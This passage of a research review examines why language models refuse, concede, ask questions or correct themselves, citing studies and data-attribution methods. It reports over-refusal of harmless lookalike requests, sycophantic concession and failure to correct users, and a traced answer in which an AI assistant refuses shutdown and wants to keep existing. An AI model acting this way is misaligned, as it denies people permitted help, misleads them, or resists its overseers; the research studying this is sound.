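The model trained on refusals with reasons declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the one trained only on reasons gave instructions. The second model still turned down a request to blow up a house by saying that doing so is illegal and dangerous. A count of phrases like "I cannot" would miss that refusal, so such counts may also underestimate how often base models decline.

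Kim and Kim blame the stock refusal, but their other experiments suggest that the fixed wording matters more than the refusal itself. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered only 44–46% of the harmless lookalikes, almost as few as with a stock refusal. With 15 different wordings of the refusal, it answered 55%. Any fixed opening seems to act as a label for a class of requests, which the model then learns to apply based on a few obvious words.

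To test this, they added the stock refusal only to training answers for requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88% to 90% when they chose any other word. The result for "money" is weaker, because the share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% when the chosen word was something else.

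The hypothesis would predict this failure from the fine-tuning data, in which all 256 safety examples were harmful requests. If "shoot" appears only in those examples, every training request containing the word ends in a refusal. A model that fits the data perfectly will then refuse to recommend a good place to shoot photographs, because it has learned the correct refusal rate for requests containing "shoot" rather than for harmful requests.

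Mistaken refusals add up because most requests are harmless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, like the chat models in *Base LLMs refuse too*. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 900 harmful ones and about 30,000 harmless ones. Even if it refused only one harmless request in 1,000, its mistaken refusals would slightly outnumber the correct ones.

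It is therefore easy to get a model to refuse plainly harmful requests, since a few hundred examples or a suitable prompt is enough. Teaching it which requests to refuse is much harder, and more refusals won't help much if the refused requests all contain the same words. The scarce examples are pairs like the house and the balloon, where the model should refuse one question and answer another that is nearly the same. Even those pairs can't cover a question about a drug's side effects when only the person asking knows what the answer is for.

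## Changing one's mind and asking questions in conversation

A pharmacist who can't tell why a stranger wants to know about a drug can ask, and can change an answer after hearing the reply. Both behaviors are common in conversation but rarer in published prose, where the writer has nobody to ask and has usually settled on a view before publishing. If language models learn this pattern, they should rarely ask questions or change their answers. They do rarely ask questions, but their response to disagreement is harder to explain, because the same model can resist changing its answer in one setting and give it up too easily in another.

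### Stubborn and easily swayed

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured both tendencies with questions about the latitude of cities. Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, first chose between two latitudes. A second prompt then presented advice from a fictitious model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or was concealed. In half of the trials, the second prompt also included Gemma's first answer. In the other half it showed "xx" instead, which left Gemma with no record of its choice, since a language model has access to its earlier answers only if they are in its prompt. Gemma then made a final choice.

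Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when it could see its initial answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the initial answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this gave it no new information.

Copying alone doesn't explain why Gemma kept visible answers. In an easier task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers planted the wrong number as Gemma's first answer, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time. Gemma's extra tendency to keep visible answers also disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. It then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Tsui found a similar blind spot in chat models, but in that benchmark a model could leave its own error uncorrected simply by ending its turn. Gemma had to give a final answer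 in every version, so the apparent author seems to matter in its own right. This fits the expert-author explanation, since writers tend to stand by their own claims more than other people's.

To judge whether Gemma gave advice the right weight, the researchers compared it with an ideal updater that follows Bayes' rule. If *p* is the confidence in the first answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, the new confidence should be

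*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

Suppose that Gemma is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Gemma's confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or 63%, and it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall by 43 points instead of 17, to 37%, which is low enough to favor switching answers.

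The formula also implies that the ideal updater switches only when its confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched at much higher confidence.

| Accuracy of the adviser who disagrees | Ideal updater switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The top row shows the most serious failure, because with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than chance and should have no influence.

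Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have, so Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is oversensitive specifically to contradiction. Some of the asymmetry may arise because confidence can't exceed 100%. In the same example, an adviser who agreed should raise Gemma's confidence from 80% to 90%, and a rise 2.58 times as large would take it past 100%. But this limit can't explain why Gemma switched answers on advice no more accurate than a coin flip. OpenAI's GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

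### Sycophancy as an overshoot

Some models give in far too readily to users who are wrong, which is a form of sycophancy. Rarity in pretraining text alone can't easily explain this, because models that had learned only from prose in which people seldom concede should concede too little.

The rate of conceding is a poor measure. In an invented example, users challenge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones from each of two models. Model A drops 10 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones, while model B drops 70 and 90. If every dropped wrong answer becomes a right one, A finishes with 150 right answers and B with 120. But B changes its mind more than twice as often, so someone who only counted changes of mind would think that B's training had filled the gap.

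Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may cause the oversensitivity, and cite earlier work in which such training increased sycophancy. The mechanism could be the same as for confident answers, where a mild preference among raters can lead to a large change in behavior. If raters like being agreed with, they may reward a concession without checking whether the user's objection was sound, and the model would then learn to concede whenever a user objects.

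The hypothesis allows for this, because its second part exempts behaviors that post-training rewards. But it only covers how often a behavior appears, and the problem with sycophancy is mainly that the behavior appears at the wrong times. A behavior that was rare in the corpus can become too common and also be triggered by the wrong things.

Human feedback may not explain Gemma's behavior, though. The adviser was another model, not a user, and if Gemma were simply deferring, it would have overvalued agreement as well as disagreement, which it didn't. Kumaran and colleagues propose testing models that haven't been trained on human feedback. If a base model also abandons its answers when the advice is no more reliable than a coin toss, human feedback can't be the whole cause.

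### Contradicting a claim nobody asked about

Sycophancy also includes failing to correct a user's mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) turned exam questions into false statements in five languages and gave them to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In the others, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement, or a professor asked for academic papers related to it.

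The models generally challenged a false statement less often when the user wanted reading material than when the user asked whether it was true, though two Qwen 3.5 models did so at nearly the same rate in both cases. Across all models and languages, 65.3% of the replies to students and professors contained some pushback. Much of it was indirect, such as calling a false claim "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". In 29.4% of the replies (60.1% for Gemini), the model mixed pushback with praise or agreement. Models also let more errors pass when the user attributed them to a textbook than to a friend. Trusting textbooks is usually sensible, but less so when the model would call the claim false if asked.

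The researchers then tested whether readers noticed the pushback. They had 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rate the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time after an indirect reply, compared with 46.7% after an explicit one. The German figures were similar. The pushback was easy to miss because it took up only two or three lines of replies that averaged 47. For Chinese speakers, the only replies that reliably helped readers recognize the inaccuracy were those that agreed first and then objected indirectly. But an even split would put only about 25 people in each group, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

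The form of the request may again trigger the reply. On the web, people usually answer a question about whether something is true with a verdict, and a request for reading with a reading list. A model that had learned both habits would call a claim false when asked whether it was true, but still provide a list when asked for reading on it. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it included no base models, and training on ratings from people who enjoy praise could produce the same replies.

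Making each reply start with "Wait a minute" recovered much of the missing pushback. In English, some models objected as often as they did when asked to verify the claim. Part of the increase came from objections to true statements. The vigilant Qwen models may have been producing this cue on their own, since over 95% of their reasoning traces contained "wait", compared with 2.7% of Gemini's.

### What a late bus can teach

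Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, found that text can also change a behavior it hardly ever shows, whereas in the earlier examples a text either showed the missing behavior or didn't. They used LoRA to fine-tune models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Two sets used the same events, with the speaker reacting like someone who believes they are incapable in one and capable in the other. Four more sets covered feeling worthless or worthy, and unlovable or lovable.

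They then gave the models multiple-choice factual questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. The first two columns of figures below show the average probability of choosing it on questions that both versions answered correctly without that option.

| Model | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version | Difference on these questions | Difference on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (three runs) | 10–13% | 3–4% | 7–9 points | 7–9 points |
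| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 4% | 17 points | 16 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15% | 4% | 11 points | 12 points |

The "incapable" models knew about as much as the "capable" ones, but were three to six times as likely to disclaim an answer they knew. The last two columns are nearly equal, so the extra doubt applied about equally to questions the models could and couldn't answer. Making a model admit ignorance more often in this way would therefore not help users tell what it knows.

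The "incapable" versions also stated confidence 0.7 to 2.3 points lower than the "capable" versions on a nine-point scale. After being told that an answer to a maths problem was wrong, they were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop instead of trying again. In Llama, they were also 11 to 47 percentage points more likely to change an answer when a user pushed back, but the difference was small in Qwen and Gemma. The "worthless" models also stated lower confidence, so that effect wasn't specific to the "incapable" training. Because these figures compare two fine-tuned versions, some of each difference may come from the "capable" training making a model bolder.

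The frequency of "I don't know" can't explain the result, because the phrase appears in four of the 343 "incapable" replies and in five of the "worthless" ones, which affected abstention less in every model. The models seem to have learned what sort of person was speaking and answered as that person would. This is good evidence for one part of the expert-author explanation, that a text's implied author affects a model's behavior well beyond what the text contains. It also suggests a risk in adding humble examples to a corpus, because a model may learn humility without learning when it is warranted.

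### How often people and models ask

Clarifying questions are part of what linguists call grounding, which is how speakers make sure they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals, and had GPT-3.5 write what the supporter, teacher or fundraiser would say next. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's at the same points to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment such as "I see".

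| Share of messages | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Emotional support: follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% |
| English lessons: clarifying question | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| English lessons: follow-up question | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Charity appeals: clarifying question | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Charity appeals: follow-up question | 8.2% | 1.7% |

The gap varies a good deal around the average and nearly disappears for follow-up questions in lessons. People, too, rarely ask clarifying questions, but these rates cover all remarks, most of which may already be clear enough.

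Shaikh and colleagues also measured agreement, which is how closely a model's use of these moves matched the person's at the same points in a conversation, beyond what chance would produce. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model, on ordinary assistant conversations and found no effect on agreement. They then trained it on preferences between pairs of answers, and agreement fell for all three moves. The rate of clarifying questions went from 0.5% to 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error, while follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16% and acknowledgments rose from 12% to 19%. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, the three moves became 7% or 12% less frequent on average, depending on the method, but agreement fell by about 40%. Preference training seems to have harmed the timing of these moves more than their frequency.

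The training data are consistent with this. The assistant asked a question in only 12% of the fine-tuning conversations. In the preference data for Mistral, 13.8% of the preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. So the fine-tuning data rarely showed the behavior and the preference data mildly discouraged it, which supports two of the rival explanations.

When told to ask questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support messages, 1.5 times as often as people did. It asked few clarifying questions, and their timing matched people's slightly less well than chance.

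### Two percent against two percent

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study, labelled real conversations from ChatGPT and Bing Chat and reported that models were three times less likely than people to clarify. The people in that comparison were the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of turns, while the models did so in 2%. In a third dataset, where a person played the assistant, the assistants also clarified in 2% of turns, so by this count models ask for clarification about as often as people do in the same role.

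Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. Models gave more than the user asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% of their turns with human assistants. Although the tasks differed, this suggests that human assistants either asked questions at better moments or needed to ask less.

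The researchers also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real requests. When a request needed no clarifying question, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked none 96% of the time. When a request did need one, they asked the right kind 2% of the time. The labels for which requests need a question are debatable, because they come from a program that predicts how a user will continue and is only modestly better than chance over all requests. For instance, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, though many people would just want the list of causes.

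The same kind of program, used to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question, raised its overall score to 54%. The models without help averaged 23%. Llama could therefore ask a suitable question when the program chose the moment.

Shaikh and colleagues point to pretraining as one source of the habit. Even models without instruction training tend to follow instructions, and the researchers think this is probably because web text contains so many instructional articles. Someone writing an article titled "How to write a resume" can't ask which job each reader wants, so the article has to cover everyone's needs, much as models do when they say more than the user asked for. Such articles pair a vague request with a long answer, so if the researchers are right, they would teach models to answer vague requests without first asking for details.

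### Rewarding the right question

Recent attempts to train models to ask clarifying questions have mostly used rewards. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used questions about financial tables, such as one that asks for a figure without naming the year when the table covers two years. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 dialogues that included clarification, but the model never asked a question in testing.

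They then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user. Besides rewarding right answers, they tried two other rewards. The timing reward gave a bonus for asking about an ambiguous question and a penalty for failing to ask about an ambiguous question or asking about a clear one. The information reward depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigned to the right answer.

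| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on dialogues only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.58 |
| Rewards for right answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| Information reward added | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| Timing reward added | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
| Both added | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |

Examples alone didn't teach the model to ask for clarification here, although a few hundred can teach refusal. The model must still have asked in some of its sampled attempts, or the rewards would have had nothing to reinforce. The timing reward made the biggest difference. It depends on human labels of which questions are ambiguous, and these labels in effect supply the trigger for asking that instructional web pages lack.

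Li and colleagues' model still asks for clarification too often. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. About three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. On ordinary trivia, however, it asked only 6% to 9% of the time.

Another project taught a model to ask better questions, but not when to ask them. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid between one and 15 of the details. Qwen3-8B had to recover them by questioning a simulated user who answered only what it asked. Its reward was the share of hidden details included in its final description. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised that share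 from 27.7% to 78.2%. With no questions allowed, the trained model recovered 13.6%, about the same as before training, so the improvement came from its questions rather than from better guessing.

The training also helped when the model questioned people. In 456 sessions, 76 participants tried to get a model to reproduce a picture and could stop answering its questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, finished sooner, and got images slightly closer to the target, but each question was about 21 words longer.

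When the trained model could choose when to stop, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details than when it had to ask every question it was allowed. This is to be expected, because M R and colleagues had fixed the number of questions in every training conversation, so training never rewarded the model for judging whether another one was worth asking.

A model also needs to ask questions that the user can answer. When a model is fixing a bug, for example, it might be most useful to ask what caused it, but the user may not know. *Asking What Matters* (2026) used 700 programming requests that left out necessary details to estimate which kinds of missing information most affect whether a coding model succeeds. It also studied which questions users can answer, then trained a model with rewards for asking questions that were both useful and answerable.

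## Tracing a behavior to the documents behind it

Shaikh and colleagues suspect that how-to articles teach models to answer vague requests without asking questions first. This is plausible, but they didn't check which documents had shaped the models' replies. Data attribution methods do this by estimating how much individual training documents contributed to something a trained model wrote.

The most direct method would be to delete a document, retrain the model and compare the results, but doing this for each of billions of documents is impractical. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply them to language models with tens of billions of parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

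### Estimating one document's effect

Suppose that a corpus has *N* documents and that *f* is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to some output. Adding another copy of a document *z* changes *f* by roughly

−(1/*N*) × ∇*f* · **H**⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*).

*L*(*z*) is the model's loss on the document. Its gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter (a number that training adjusts) increases. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters the opposite way. The Hessian, **H**, measures how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves upward as the parameters leave their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the estimated movement small in directions that would make the model much worse at predicting everything else, and allows more movement in directions that would make it only slightly worse. ∇*f* converts the movement of the parameters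 into a change in the output.

A model with one parameter can illustrate the calculation. An invented corpus contains 100 visible errors, of which writers corrected 20. Let *p* be the probability that a writer corrects a visible error. The best fit is *p* = 0.2. If the output of interest is a correction, *f* is ln *p* and its gradient is 1/*p*, or 5. The Hessian is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), or 6.25, and its inverse is 0.16.

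| | Adding a corrected error | Adding an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | −5 | 1.25 |
| Estimated change in ln *p* | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Estimated new *p* | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| New *p* after actually refitting | 20.8% | 19.8% |

Influence scores are much harder to compute for large models. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, which is rarely true. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence scores for neural networks poorly match the results of actual retraining. The scores better estimate how a model would change if it were trained on one more document while being kept close to its current parameters and predictions.

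### Searching for the same words

Text matching is simpler and much faster. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches everything the open OLMo models trained on, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A sorted index lets it look up a phrase without reading through the corpus, and it handles a typical answer in about 4.5 seconds. It finds stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training text, keeps those that are long or contain unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each.

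When an OLMo model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found pages with the same words, which are a useful start for checking the fact. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes. The model might have written the same sentence without those pages, and the search misses any document that taught it the fact in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool can't find the source of longer pieces of code once someone renames the variables. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral judgments and found 86% of the matching text in the model's intermediate reasoning and about 1% in its decisions, possibly because the decisions were short.

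Text matching is even less useful for tracing dispositions. "Wait, that's wrong" probably appears in so many documents that finding ten of them explains little about why a model corrects itself. When a model leaves an error uncorrected, there is no phrase to search for.

### Facts, procedures and later corrections

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the pretraining texts that most raised the probability of an answer where an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it wants to continue existing. For the smallest model, the top texts had little in common with the answer beyond words such as "existing", and one was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal wants the crew to stay, and the second was about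 a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. The researchers conclude that such role-playing mostly imitates similar behavior in the training text.

For simple facts, word order mattered a lot. The texts that most influenced "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. When the researchers wrote invented facts in the reverse order, most of the influence disappeared. If corrections work the same way, a notice that gives the right figure before the old mistake would teach a model little about what should follow a mistake.

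Influence was also spread over many texts. The researchers found no output that depended on just a few documents, except for famous quotations, whose most influential texts contained the quotation itself.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, each answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. The top 500 documents for a factual question contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For maths problems, the figures were 7% and 0% respectively. The top documents for maths showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers. One, for example, contained JavaScript that calculates the slope of a line. A document that influenced the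 answer to one slope problem also tended to influence the answers to others.

Those 5 million documents were only a sample of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues accept that the maths answers could have come from documents too rare to appear in the sample, though they think this unlikely for simple arithmetic. Missing documents would be a more serious problem for a rare behavior. If a sample includes one in every 1,000 documents, and 500 documents in the corpus show the behavior, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

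In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. One reason is that a change in a model's parameters does not always produce a matching change in its behavior.

In *Under the Influence* (November 2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested influence functions on cases where the right answer was known. They removed every sentence with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"), from a corpus. They then trained small models with and without those sentences to confirm that the models had learned the pattern from them, and checked whether influence functions picked them out. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they didn't always have the property, and the results varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. They also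 cite earlier work in which an influence method was worse than keyword search at finding documents that state a given fact. A list of influential documents is therefore more useful for suggesting an explanation than for confirming one.

### Two tokens that bring out reasoning

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues went beyond rankings and edited the training text, then retrained the model. They had noticed that the first words of a base model's answer strongly affect the rest.

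To find good openings, researchers listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that a model was most likely to write. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 maths problems, then picked the opening that gave the most consistent answers to the same problem, a method that needs no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, this was a paragraph break followed by "Okay". Starting the model's answers this way raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. No opening they tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much, which fits how little backtracking other Llama models showed in Countdown.

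The cue also brought out the wording of checking and backtracking. The next table comes from a smaller set of answers by Olmo-3-7B.

| Opening | Accuracy | Answers with a checking phrase | Answers with a backtracking phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 42% | 49% | 48% |
| "Okay" | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| "To" | 57% | 5% | 0% |
| "Answer" | 17% | 1% | 1% |

The backtracking count includes words such as "hmm" and "wait", so it overstates how often the model really changed course.

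Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65, which seems to account for most of the benefit of the training. When the trained model wrote the opening and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy was 78%. With the roles reversed, it was 44%, barely better than the base model alone. As with "Wait", the base model could already do what was needed after the right word but didn't write that word often enough. Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, so longer post-training could add more.

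Part of Olmo's training text is an obvious possible source of the cue. Its mid-training, a planned stage of next-token training late in pretraining, includes 148,607 synthetic reasoning traces, about 83% of which start with "Okay". To test whether this caused the effect, the researchers retrained the model from the same checkpoint on three versions of a 10-billion-token mixture. The table shows accuracy on the competition problems. Accuracy is lower than before mainly because the retraining was a tenth as long as the usual mid-training.

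| Training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 32% | 2% |
| "Okay" changed to "chicken" throughout | 23% | 38% | 37% |
| The same, with many "Question:" labels changed to "Okay," | 27% | 0.2% | 40% |

When trained on the original text, the model made up a problem about chicken nuggets if its answer started with "Chicken". After the first edit to the text, it solved the problem it had been given when its answer started with "Chicken". After the second edit, it wrote a new question instead of an answer when it started with "Okay". A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" work about as well as "Think step by step". These experiments are strong evidence that a cue gets its effect from what follows it in the training text.

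Removing "Okay" from mid-training nearly eliminated the model's tendency to write it after a paragraph break, reducing the probability from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. "Okay" still worked as a cue, though, probably because earlier pretraining had already given it some effect. The removal also raised accuracy without any cue by nearly ten percentage points, which the researchers don't fully explain.

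"Hmm" opens only 13 of the traces, yet it worked almost as well as "Okay" (30% versus 32%). It presumably also appears inside traces and elsewhere on the web before someone thinks a problem over, so 13 understates how often the training data uses it this way. Still, what usually follows a word seems to matter more than how many traces it opens.

The cue helped only when it came early. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when "Okay" was inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, but 23% to 30% when it was inserted from the third paragraph on, below the 38% without it. This is discouraging for self-correction, which starts partway through an answer, although "Okay" isn't a correction marker and "Wait" might work better there.

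Wang and colleagues then tested refusal, using harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Without a cue, the base Olmo model refused 56% of the harmful requests and 5.5% of the harmless ones. Opening with an apology raised these rates to 99% and 89%. The reasoning cue made the model more selective, with rates of 82% and 4%. With some other openings, it refused harmful requests less often than without a cue. The gain in selectivity was specific to Olmo. In two Qwen base models, the same reasoning cue lowered refusals of harmful requests.

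The evidence linking refusal to particular documents is weaker than the evidence for reasoning. The researchers compared the model's activations with those produced by training documents. After an apology, the activations became more like those for documents containing refusals, and after the reasoning cue, more like those for reasoning traces. But similarity doesn't establish cause, and the researchers didn't edit the training text to test the link to refusal. Two openings also had opposite effects on how often the model refused, although both moved the activations toward those for reasoning traces.

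### Hedging, refusal and sycophancy

Very little work traces such behaviors to particular pretraining documents, and none seems to do so for self-correction. The closest study of hedging is Xia, Schoenegger and Roth's *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026). They asked OLMo and Llama models factual questions, then asked for the probability that each answer was right. For each answer, they used a keyword search to find ten training documents related to the question and answer, and ten related to statements of confidence. They then compared the documents' gradients with the gradient for the model's output, without using a Hessian.

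In OLMo2-13B, documents about the subject scored higher than documents about confidence 0.78 times for every time they scored lower. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate the language of confidence without learning when it is justified. However, leaving the stated confidence out of the calculation barely changed the ratios. The researchers take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the scores have little to do with the confidence the model expressed. They did not retrain any model to find out.

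*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) fits a simple rule that predicts when a model refuses, then estimates how each fine-tuning example would change that rule. This could help developers find the examples behind needless refusals, but the method doesn't cover pretraining.

Work on sycophancy traces the behavior to stages of training rather than to documents. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Base models seldom dropped an answer when a user objected, while every post-trained model showed this behavior. This is good evidence that post-training produces sycophancy, as Kumaran and colleagues suspected, but human preferences may not be the main source. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly training examples align with a "sycophancy direction"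 in a model's activations and found that preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than ordinary fine-tuning data.

### When the documents are missing

Even a perfect attribution method would rank only the documents in a corpus. The top of the list would look much the same whether the corpus had a hundred good examples of a behavior or a hundred million.

Adding up the scores doesn't measure scarcity either. In the one-parameter model, each of the 20 corrected errors raises ln *p* by 0.04 and each of the 80 uncorrected ones lowers it by 0.01, so the total is zero. If writers had corrected only one error in 100, that one would raise ln *p* by 0.99, the other 99 would lower it by 0.01 each, and the total would again be zero. These effects balance at the best fit, whatever the rate of correction. In large models the balance is only approximate, but the total still doesn't measure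 scarcity.

The formula can also score a document that isn't in the corpus, as Grosse and colleagues did with their invented facts. A researcher could write a self-correction and estimate what adding it would do. But the estimate holds only for small changes. Adding 100 corrected errors to the one-parameter model's training data would raise *p* from 20% to 60%, whereas multiplying the estimate for one correction by 100 gives over 1,000%, which is impossible for a probability.

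To show that a behavior is weak because examples are missing, researchers have to add or remove examples and retrain. Changing "okay" to "chicken" doesn't test this, because the number of reasoning traces stays the same. Wang and colleagues came closer when they raised the share of traces in the final training text of a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, from 0.55% to 10% and kept the total length fixed. Accuracy rose from 5% to 10% without a cue and from 19% to 25% with "Okay". However, the extra traces may have taught the model some maths as well as a habit of deliberating.

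The results of removing examples are harder to interpret, because models can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed every instance of an unusual English construction ("a beautiful five days") and found that models still learned it from related ones. They also describe another experiment in which models failed to learn from indirect evidence. But a corpus without a single "Wait, that's wrong" would still contain examples of teachers correcting students and editors correcting authors. If a model trained on it still corrected some of its own errors, that wouldn't prove that the missing examples had no effect.

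## When a missing behavior can be added after pretraining

Two attempts to teach correction with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, had very different results. Ye and colleagues gained almost nothing from it in a model pretrained on clean maths puzzles. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui used it to train a web-pretrained Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced the model's blind spot for errors in its own answers by about three quarters. This may be because web text contains at least indirect examples of correction, while the clean puzzles contained none.

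One explanation is that late training can activate what a model learned in pretraining but is poor at building anything new. The same fine-tuning would then close a gap quickly in one model and hardly at all in another. Most of the evidence fits this explanation, but the two LoRA experiments differ in so many ways that they are a poor test of it on their own.

### Two LoRA results compared

| | Puzzle model | Llama-3.1-8B |
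|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 120 million | 8 billion |
| Corrections in the pretraining text | none | some |
| LoRA training | 26 to 39 billion tokens | at most 11 million tokens |
| Errors in the test | the model's own | inserted by the researcher |
| Measure | puzzles solved | inserted errors corrected |
| Before LoRA | 91.8% | 2% to 14% |
| After LoRA | 85.2% to 92.9% | 23% to 62% |

The best evidence for activation comes from Llama. Before fine-tuning, it corrected 2.0% of the errors that Tsui had placed in its answers to the harder maths problems, and afterwards it corrected 23.2%. Adding the word "Wait" raised the original model's rate to 19.4% without any training, so a single word produced about four fifths of the gain from fine-tuning on these problems. The puzzle model had no equivalent of "Wait". Its correction marker, the BACK token, had never appeared in its pretraining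 text, so LoRA had to teach the model both what the token meant and when to write it.

The two measures also capture different things. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 8% of puzzles and never corrects one. Fine-tuning then teaches it to correct half of its mistakes, but the false starts in the training text also cause it to make mistakes in 16% of puzzles. Ye and colleagues' measure, the share of puzzles solved, would stay at 92%, while Tsui's, the share of mistakes corrected, would rise from 0% to 50%. Something like this may have happened at the lowest LoRA rank, where excluding the false starts from the loss recovered most of the lost accuracy. The puzzle model also had little room to improve, since it already solved over 90% of puzzles.

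The errors also differed, because Tsui inserted mistakes into problems that Llama could often solve. Models have more trouble catching their own natural mistakes, even when those mistakes are presented as the user's. Llama's improvement on inserted errors is therefore a poor guide to how many of its natural mistakes it would now correct.

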